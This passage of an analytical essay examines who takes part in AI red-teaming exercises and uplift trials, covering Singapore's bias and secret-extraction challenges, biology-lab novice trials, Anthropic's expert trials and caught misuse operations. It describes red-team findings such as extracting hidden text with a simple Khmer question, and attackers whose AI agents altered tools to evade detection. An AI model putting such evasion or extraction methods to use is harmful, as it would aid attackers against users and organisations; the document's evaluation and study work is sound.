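Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and the value the study measures. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to take part, and zero if participation is unrelated to that value. The second term depends on f, the share of the population that takes part, and is large when f is small. The third, σ, is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's values differ. If everyone had the same value, σ would be zero and any volunteer would represent the population.

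The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so with 457 volunteers the second term is about 760. Suppose a quarter of adults could make one of the applications break its rules within an hour, and that these people are three times as likely as other adults to enrol. They would then make up half the volunteers, and the exercise would give an estimate of 50%, twice the true figure. In the formula, the correlation ρ is only about 0.00076 and σ is 0.433, so the error is 0.00076 × 760 × 0.433, or about 25 percentage points. A random sample of just three adults would be about as accurate on average, with a root-mean-square error of 25 points.

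More publicity would not necessarily help. If ten times as many people enrolled with the same threefold imbalance, half of them would still be skilled.

In his example from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and appearing as a supporter in a large survey's data. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters would be no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

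The 139 methods found in Arlington are still valid findings. Choosing testers by score deliberately favors skilled people, which helps in a search for methods but makes any estimate about the wider population unreliable.

### Local experts and an online crowd in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) worked with Humane Intelligence on an exercise about cultural bias in November and December 2024. The first participants were invited. One partner institute in each of nine countries (China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam) helped find local experts, and 54 came to Singapore. Each country's delegation had five red-teamers and one annotator, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024).

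The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the challenge's participants as mainly experts in culture and language rather than AI. Kundu, Tan and colleagues say in *Red Teaming for Trust* (2025) that the participants represented academic and research institutions. However, several partner institutes specialise in AI, and Japan's delegation came from two universities, a research centre for language models, the country's AI Safety Institute and its Deep Learning Association. The Indian experts described prejudice against manual labourers and domestic workers, but recruitment through research institutes was unlikely to reach people who do those jobs.

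Before travelling, the experts helped decide what to test by giving examples of prejudice in their countries and voting on which kinds mattered most. India added caste, South Korea added physical appearance, and Vietnam raised a bias in favour of older people. IMDA then asked the red-teamers to write as ordinary users would, without hacking tricks, for two hours of English testing and two hours of multilingual testing. They earned more points for getting a biased reply with fewer prompts.

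From 9 to 20 December, 308 people from seven of the countries did similar tasks online. They could log in at any time and did not have to travel, but they still needed an internet connection and advance approval.

| Part of the exercise | Replies testers flagged as biased | Flags annotators accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
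| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

IMDA takes the difference between the first two rows as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English. But the testers flagged only replies they already considered biased, so these are not failure rates. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies in English and 1,000 in Malay, and 100 in each language are biased. If testers flag all the biased replies plus 100 harmless ones in English and 50 harmless ones in Malay, annotators will accept 50% of the English flags and 67% of the Malay ones, even though the model's failure rate is 10% in both languages.

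IMDA's staff and associates scored the English conversations, while each delegation's annotator scored those in regional languages. The delegations' annotators may have recognised prejudice that outsiders would miss, but they were also judging their own teammates in a competition with prizes.

The number of accepted flags gives somewhat better evidence. In sessions of equal length, the 45 red-teamers averaged about nine accepted flags each in English and 21 in regional languages. Fluency could explain some of that difference, as could practice if the English session came first. Afterwards, the delegations from India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore said that harmful replies were easier to get in English, while the other five said the opposite. IMDA reports relatively high acceptance rates for Indonesian and Malay, so the testers' impressions conflict with the official figures for those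 languages.

The exercise also had gaps within countries. India's delegation tested no Indian language except Hindi, and Singapore's tested Malay but not Tamil, which organisers added online. The delegates told the University of Tokyo's writers that the platform was buggy, and they wanted future events to include students and volunteers with more time to prepare prompts and analyse the conversations.

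### Later exercises

Singapore's next challenge, in 2026, had more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. They tried to extract secret text from simulated applications and were scored on whether they got the right text. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), one participant needed just over an hour and 58 techniques to get the secret in English, but got it immediately in Khmer with a simple question. This is a single case, and the participant may have learned from the English attempts. The full results also showed greater weakness in regional languages, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*. This scoring avoids much of the earlier disagreement among annotators, but it would not work for stereotypes because there is no secret text to find.

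Other organisers now use prizes to attract skilled people. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched a public contest offering $300,000 for ways to jailbreak models from leading companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In *Generative Red Team 3*, AI Village, one of the DEF CON organisers, describes a later event that pays people to find errors and omissions in the tests that developers use to measure their models. Prizes help people who cannot afford to work for nothing only if those people expect to win. Someone who knows how a chatbot insults people in their village, but has never heard of a jailbreak, has little reason to enter.

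Microsoft has taken a different approach with its External Red Team Alliance, a network of universities, researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). Such a network can look for people with particular knowledge instead of waiting for them to volunteer, but it can reach only its partners' contacts.

### The organisers' case and the critics' replies

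*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues for public exercises because most people able to red-team at scale work for AI companies, and company teams tend to use the companies' own categories of harm. It also argues that public exercises bring in outsiders who know local norms, help smaller companies that cannot afford a red team, and give civil society some say over how AI develops.

The argument from local knowledge has the best evidence. One Singaporean tester asked for a conversation among three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drinker Siva and the drug user Razif. These are Chinese, Indian and Malay names, and the pairings match local stereotypes about each group. A tester who did not recognise the names would have seen a harmless story. But this happened in the invited part of the exercise, so it supports recruiting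 local people but not necessarily open enrolment.

Local testers can also see bias where there may be none. Some prompts forced a model to choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA notes that the model may have picked the group mentioned first, and suggests reversing the order to check.

Public exercises are less independent than they may appear. Developers volunteered the systems for both American exercises, so both the systems and the participants were self-selected. AI Singapore helped choose the testers for Singapore's exercise and made one of the four models they tested, although code names concealed which model was which. The organisers completed a report on the Arlington exercise, but nobody published it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that this was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Feffer and colleagues ask whether red teaming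 is a "silver bullet or security theater", and an exercise is closer to security theater when the public never learns the results.

An open call is more legitimate than a private list in the sense that it is fairer, because it gives more people a chance to take part. But it does not give 457 volunteers the authority to speak for 265 million adults, most of whom probably never heard of the exercise.

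Drawing on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that such events let the public test systems companies have already built, but not influence what companies build. They still see value in the events as public education, which does not require a representative sample. The Singapore workshops partly met their objection because the experts chose which prejudices to look for, but the developers still decided what to do about the replies.

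## How much AI helps novices: a laboratory trial and a computer-based study

A red team can show that a model will give a user instructions for something dangerous, but not whether the user could follow them. Researchers test that with uplift trials. They give one group an AI model and the internet, give another only the internet, and set both the same tasks. Uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups.

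Unlike red-teamers, participants in an uplift trial are part of what the researchers measure, because the same model may help some people greatly and others not at all. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends describing each trial by its AI system, outcome, population and comparison, instead of calling it a "human uplift study".

Uplift trials may also use models with some safeguards switched off, so they do not show whether the safeguards would have worked. Suppose an unguarded model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task from 6% to 16%, but safeguards stop nine in ten novices from getting the model's help. The average rise among all novices is then one percentage point instead of ten. A developer needs an uplift trial to estimate the ten-point rise and a red team to estimate how many novices get past the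 safeguards, and both estimates depend on which novices take part.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help for novices in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions each. They used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together model how a scientist would build a virus from its genetic sequence.

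A statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had already taken a four-hour lesson in using AI. Participants worked alone and received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work, so they had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

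The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. A one-sided test for a benefit from AI found no evidence of one (P = 0.759).

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) |
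| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **−1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9)** |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The best evidence of a benefit is for growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without succeeded at this task, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But leaving out people who stopped coming weakens the comparison, because access to AI may have affected who stayed. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive.

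They then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, more of the AI group than of the other group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones, so a group that starts well tends to lead at many steps. A statistical model that allows for this gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

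Hong and colleagues pooled the trial's tasks and estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The range is wide mainly because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rate of 6.6% without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to 12.3%. A trial would need roughly 440 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting that increase. The result is good evidence against the very large effect many experts expected, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

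### What held the novices back

One explanation for the low completion rates is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing something or watching it done. A chatbot can describe how to keep cells free of contamination, but a beginner may learn more from seeing someone do it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices could not tell when a model was wrong, or did not know what to ask next. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

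The novices may also have used the models badly. Some hardly used them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But people who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so poor use of AI doesn't obviously explain failure at that task.

Bad advice from the models seems to have mattered more for assembling DNA. Researchers from SecureBio and the policy institute RAND read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people as requesting the correct materials, but many had requested several sets, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

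The 16% success rate for this task therefore combines two smaller obstacles:

(29 ÷ 77 with a workable plan) × (12 ÷ 29 who then carried it out) = 38% × 41% = 16%

If the hands-on work had been the only obstacle, the whole group's success rate could have been much higher, though probably below 41%, because people who recognised a workable plan may also have been better at carrying it out.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, since some forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial gives this argument some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. However, few people in either group completed the other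 core tasks, and the trial did not include obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or combining the tasks into a single project.

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had a more encouraging result for AI but was too small to establish much. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology and asked them to get bacteria to produce a particular harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a 2024 model, while the other five had only the internet.

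On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed every stage. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and a laboratory test confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. If AI made no difference, a completion gap at least this large would occur about 26% of the time on the first attempt and about half the time after the second. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the completion rates do not show what novices could have done alone.

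Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should concentrate on how AI changes people's work, because participants vary too much for a simple test of whether AI helps. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observations like this can reveal a problem without a large sample, but they cannot show how many novices it would stop.

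### Biology questions at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when novices answered questions than when they did laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. The study used eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

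Ten people with what the researchers describe as non-science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people with backgrounds in science or engineering did programming tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI.

The study's best-known result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to about three and a half times as high.

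The low starting point makes a large ratio easier to reach. Several tests gave credit only to people who identified every correct statement in a list of 4 to 10. Someone guessing at random on a list of five statements would get them all right 3% of the time. On one virology test, novices without AI scored 5%, not much better than guessing, while those with AI scored 28%.

Novices with AI beat experts without AI on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On the virology test, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. On the fourth test, which covered molecular biology, the experts still scored higher, 33% to 25%.

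AI models working alone usually did better than novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices with AI. Many novices checked the models' answers, and some may have replaced right answers with wrong ones. The clearest exception was a very hard general exam, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. However, the researchers stopped using that exam early because a few participants had found questions from it online.

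The paper also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. This figure is based on comments participants wrote after each task about what had helped or frustrated them, not on a direct question about safeguards. AI models searched the comments for signs of trouble with safeguards. Someone who met a refusal and rephrased the question might not have thought it worth mentioning.

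The figure also warrants caution because the same method detected refusals by an AI model in the comments of 22% of participants working without AI, nearly as many as the 25% among those who had it. The percentages are also consistent with a total of 77 cases, but the study had only 57 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once. When the researchers gave the longest virology task to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. The safeguards evidently did not prevent a large uplift on most tasks, but the study does not show how often participants encountered them or how they got past them.

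### How both results can hold

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies. If AI had multiplied the odds of success in the laboratory by 4.16, about 23% of the AI group would have completed the core tasks. The upper end of the trial's 95% interval corresponds to only 17%.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A written question requires only a correct answer, but a laboratory task also requires people to carry it out. Suppose AI raises the chance of finding a workable plan from 20% to 60%, but people carry one out successfully only 10% of the time. AI then triples the success rate, but only from 2% to 6%, an increase that a trial of 153 people could easily miss. If a second task needs a different plan that the AI gets wrong, the combined success rate may not rise at all.

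Time also matters. A tool that finds information quickly is a great help to someone with 90 minutes to answer a question, but over 156 hours in a laboratory, a person without AI has more opportunity to catch up by searching the web, watching videos and trying again. One result from the computer study fits this explanation. For the longest task, the researchers gave every participant the paper on which the task was based. Participants without AI scored 58% and those with it 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper removed much of the advantage AI would have given in finding it.

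Differences between the models probably explain less. Both studies included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The laboratory group also faced fewer safeguards, which should have made its uplift larger.

The participants' experience with AI may have mattered more. The laboratory trial gave everyone a four-hour lesson, whereas some of the biology novices in the computer study had already worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them. Biology knowledge seems a less likely explanation, since half of the laboratory participants were studying biological subjects and AI still helped them less. To separate the effects of people and tasks, researchers would need to give the same participants both kinds of task.

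### The novices who did not take part

The word "novice" covers people with very different abilities, from a biology undergraduate who has never grown cells to a film graduate who has never studied biology.

| Study | How people came to take part | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Advertisements at Boston-area universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events | 153 people, 81% of them undergraduates, with an average age of about 24 |
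| Zhang and colleagues, written questions | Mostly in-person staff, paid by the hour | Ten people who had studied subjects such as English, film, psychology and computer science |
| Zhang and colleagues, programming | Selected for an engineering background and knowledge of Python, a programming language | 47 people |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Recruited from the laboratory's existing employees | Ten people with no experience of laboratory biology |

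Random assignment makes the groups within a trial comparable to each other, but they may still differ from novices who never enrolled. In the computer-based study, the plan for the written questions was to collect nearly 400 attempts from only ten people, and another ten might have benefited more or less.

For an uplift trial, the bias formula becomes

coverage bias = W × (uplift among people covered − uplift among people missed)

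where W is again the share of the target population that the frame misses. Missing people who are simply better or worse at the task does not bias the estimate of uplift. The bias arises if AI helps them by a different amount.

In the laboratory trial, 127 participants took a reasoning test. Their average score was about 115, on a scale where the general population averages 100 and about 84% of people score below 115. Participants with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells, both with and without AI. If the same relationship holds for people with average scores, their success rate would be somewhat under 40% without AI, compared with 55% in the trial, and a little over 50% with AI, compared with 69%. This projection is rough because few participants had low scores. It suggests that the trial may overstate how well ordinary novices would do, but give a fair estimate of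 how much AI would help them.

The trial was too small to rule out differences between groups in how much AI helped. It found no significant sign that biology experience changed the benefit of AI for growing cells, but the estimate was so uncertain that participants with one standard deviation more experience might have benefited anywhere from about a third as much as the others to a third more, measured in odds. The range of experience was also narrow, because the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the relevant techniques. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. For that reason, some researchers consider trained people the more important group to test.

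Several kinds of novice were absent or scarce:

- **Tradespeople and others with daytime jobs.** The laboratory trial required people to attend for four hours every weekday, in the morning or early afternoon, for eight weeks. At least 82% of participants studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A dental technician or an electrician may already have the manual skill that a student lacks and need only the information, which AI can supply. No study here tested that.
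- **People with a strong motive.** Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, so they were not idle. But the rules forbade them to study the tasks at home, and the trial ended after eight weeks. A determined attacker could keep going for a year.
- **Teams.** Participants in both laboratory studies worked alone. If five people each had the AI group's 5.2% chance of completing the core tasks and worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 23%. A team that divided the work and shared its mistakes might do better.
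- **People practised in using AI for laboratory work.** The testers in the computer study who had experience with AI did no laboratory work, and most people in the laboratory trial were still learning how to use AI for it.

Recruiting these people would be difficult. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that researchers can draw participants from a representative population. They suggest that pay could imitate a malicious actor's motivation, but warn that it might attract people who care mainly about the money. They also recommend recording participants' characteristics in as much detail as ethics rules allow. Readers could then at least see what kind of novices the researchers tested.

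### From mid-2025 to late 2026

Developers have since replaced every model in these studies, so the results are a poor guide to how much current AI helps. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the laboratory trial. The mid-2025 models also did much worse when people wrote poor prompts. If newer models handle such prompts better, novices should benefit especially, because they are the most likely to leave out an important detail.

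The reanalysis allows a rough estimate of how much correct advice could have raised the AI group's success rate. Sixty people in the group got as far as requesting materials for assembling DNA. If all 60 had received and followed correct advice, and had then succeeded at the same 41% rate as those with a workable plan, about 25 of the group's 77 members (32%) would have completed the task. The actual rate was 16%, and the internet group's was 18%. The true figure would probably be lower than 32%, for the reason given earlier, but the calculation shows that one improvement in the models could produce a large uplift where the trial found no measurable one.

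Newer evidence also comes from testing models without novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data and describes improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Good scores on such tasks suggest that a model could help someone understand a failed experiment. But mid-2025 models also did well on biology tests, and the experts who expected them to help novices in the laboratory mostly misjudged how much they would help.

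The results without AI should remain useful for longer, because they do not depend on the model. A later trial that used similar tasks and recruited similar people could compare its internet group's completion rate with the 6.6% who completed the core tasks in 2025. A researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, helped run the trial and considers this baseline one of its main contributions. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and the researcher proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million.

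In repeated trials, researchers would need the same kinds of participants as before to find out whether newer models help more, but different kinds to find out whether AI helps other novices more. If a 2027 trial tested electricians with a new model and found a large uplift, nobody could tell whether the electricians or the model had made the difference. Researchers could avoid this by recruiting students and electricians as separate strata and randomly assigning people within each to work with or without AI. The students' results would then show how much the models had changed, and the electricians' results would show how much the first trial had missed by not including them.

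## Skilled and well-resourced attackers

Some critics of novice trials think researchers should test trained people first, because trained people can ask more precise questions, judge the answers and act on the good ones. As models improve, trained people should benefit before novices do. A developer who waits for a trial to show uplift among novices may therefore learn of the danger long after trained people began to benefit.

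Trained people have also been behind some of the best-known attacks. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientists among its members. Those scientists also tried to make biological weapons and failed, so even trained attackers can have gaps in their expertise that a model might fill.

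The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If untrained people outnumber trained biologists by a thousand to one, and are equally likely to want to kill on a large scale, a tiny gain for each of them could matter as much as a large gain for a few biologists. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also question whether a lack of hands-on skill would stop an attacker. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

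### A sum over types of attacker

The dispute turns on how many attackers of each type there are, how much AI helps them and how much harm they would do if they succeeded:

expected added harm = sum over types of (number who would try × uplift × harm from a success)

Uplift here means the rise in an attacker's chance of success. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Type of attacker | Number who would try | Uplift (points) | Deaths from a success | Expected added deaths |
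|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Trained individuals | 1 | 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Well-resourced teams | 1 | 5 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

On these figures, the single well-resourced team accounts for about three-quarters of the added deaths. But if the uplift for novices were 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.01, novices would account for as many deaths as the team. A trial would need more than 9,000 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.11%. The laboratory trial of 153 novices could not rule out a rise of nearly seven percentage points, so it cannot settle the dispute.

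The figure for trained individuals could also be too high, because someone who would probably succeed without AI has little room to improve. An uplift trial can test that, but it cannot show how many attackers there are or how much harm each would do. Those figures have to come from sources such as crime records and intelligence, which contain few examples of the worst attacks.

### Anthropic's trials with experts

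Anthropic's June system card for Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, has a separate threshold for each side of this dispute (Anthropic, 2026). A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

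Panels of specialists in chemical and biological defence, including an outside panel from the consulting firm Deloitte, tested the model. Anthropic also ran three more structured exercises and repeated one of them for later models.

| Model and exercise | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, biological scenarios | Five teams of three: a biologist with a PhD, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models | None reported | Teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages; every plan had critical gaps |
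| Mythos 5, chemistry | Ten chemists with PhDs, working alone | Seven with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate uplift |
| Mythos 5, crop protection | Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in language models | Three specialists and three generalists, all with the model | Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Mythos 5.1, crop protection | Five biologists with PhDs, paired in the same way | Two specialists and three generalists, all with the model | Specialists slightly ahead |

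In the crop exercise, which Anthropic used as a harmless stand-in for weapons work, teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against a fictional engineered plant disease. Graders estimated that the Mythos 5 teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic took the generalists' success as its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability, because it suggested the model had made up for their lack of specialist knowledge.

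Six teams are too few to show that generalists do better than specialists. If the two groups were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two places 20% of the time. The exercise also doesn't show that specialists would have done better without the model, because every team used it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, in a card published in September, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart.

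The chemistry trial had a control group, but it included only three people. Anthropic reports significant uplift over that group without giving the scores. Experts are hard to compare this way because their abilities already differ so much. Suppose chemists' abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each chemist's score varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10. A trial with separate groups would need about 160 chemists to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain. With groups of seven and three, it could reliably detect only a gain of more than 40 points.

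A crossover trial would need far fewer people. Each chemist would do two equally difficult tasks, one with the model and one without, and half would start with the model. Differences in ability would then cancel out, so about 18 chemists would be enough. The design fails if what people learn from the first task helps them with the second.

Anthropic sometimes calls the chemists and the biological scenario teams "non-expert", apparently because they did not specialise in weapons. Studies of novices use similar words for people who have never worked in a laboratory. A reader who sees that "non-experts" benefited from Mythos 5 could easily mistake this for a finding about novices, although nearly everyone tested had a doctorate or professional experience.

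These exercises suggest that some training helps people use the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more useful scientific help to people with more expertise. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The people who gain most might therefore be scientists working slightly outside their own field, who can recognise a bad answer but lack one piece of specialist knowledge.

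### Expert ratings and the decision on Mythos 5

Anthropic's decisions also depended on ratings by small panels. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate uplift from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts rated the model 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. The chemistry average was therefore 2, but would have been 3 without the third expert. No expert had yet given any model a 4.

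For the first time, Anthropic also asked some of its research fellows in science and engineering to attempt a weapon design. Their plans were only marginally feasible. Fellows are easy to recruit and to trust with dangerous material, but because they work at an AI company, they probably use its models better than most outsiders do.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, mainly because it rarely produced new ideas and often went along with flawed plans. But Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Anthropic said it sent most biology and chemistry requests in Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, to a weaker model because of concern about such actors and the models' growing ability to do real scientific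 work.

This was a cautious response to limited evidence. The three exercises for Mythos 5 involved at most 37 people, and nobody could check in a laboratory whether the participants' designs would work. All five biological scenario teams also settled on the same broad type of weapon. This may reflect the model's tendencies more than the teams' preferences, since participants testing Mythos 5.1 also found that it kept returning to one design. The five teams may therefore not have been independent tests.

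Anthropic recruited more people for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. In 27 of the 32 cases, participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. A team with expertise in bacteria-infecting viruses wrote the highest-rated report, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in capability before release.

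### Students and experts at OpenAI

In 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students a series of questions about creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The experts' larger gain fits the argument that trained people benefit first, but neither gain was statistically significant.

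For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both released in 2025, OpenAI asked experts to judge the uplift instead. The experts tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that did not refuse harmful requests, then scored how much it could help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI mainly wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice closer to competence.

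This method is quick and gives detailed comments on each step. But no novices take part, so the score for novices is an expert's guess. Such guesses can be badly wrong, as the forecasts for the 2025 laboratory trial were. An expert's rating of help for people like herself is more direct evidence, although she may still mistake a convincing answer for a useful one.

### The attackers that developers have caught

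The attackers that developers have caught look very different from the testers that developers recruit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations involved suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. A few cases involved biology. The news outlet WDBO reports that unnamed actors tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

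Many of these attackers had resources that testers do not. One activist used stolen credentials to access AI models. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, and its AI agents kept modifying the group's tools until security products no longer detected them. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, worked separately and used their own methods to pursue the same kind of extortion. One stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

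A few attackers may already be among the testers. One of the extortionists claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. If the claim is true, an open bounty can reach people no company would knowingly hire, but it pays only for what they choose to report.

Attackers' skill is a poor guide to how much AI contributes. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period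 to 56% in the second, partly because more people with low or moderate skill were using AI during live attacks. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed.

For cyberattacks, this weakens the case for testing only with experts. The argument doesn't easily apply to biology, where an attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as instructions. The score also depends partly on judgement, because Anthropic's own model graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools.

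The sample of banned accounts also has coverage error. It includes only people who used Claude and got caught, and Guru and colleagues kept only those whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail. The cases in the misuse report are even less typical, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones. In November 2026 the news site CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had described attackers pairing automated tools with cheap open models. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer will never appear in Anthropic's records. These records can therefore show that a type of attacker exists, but not what share of attackers belong to it.

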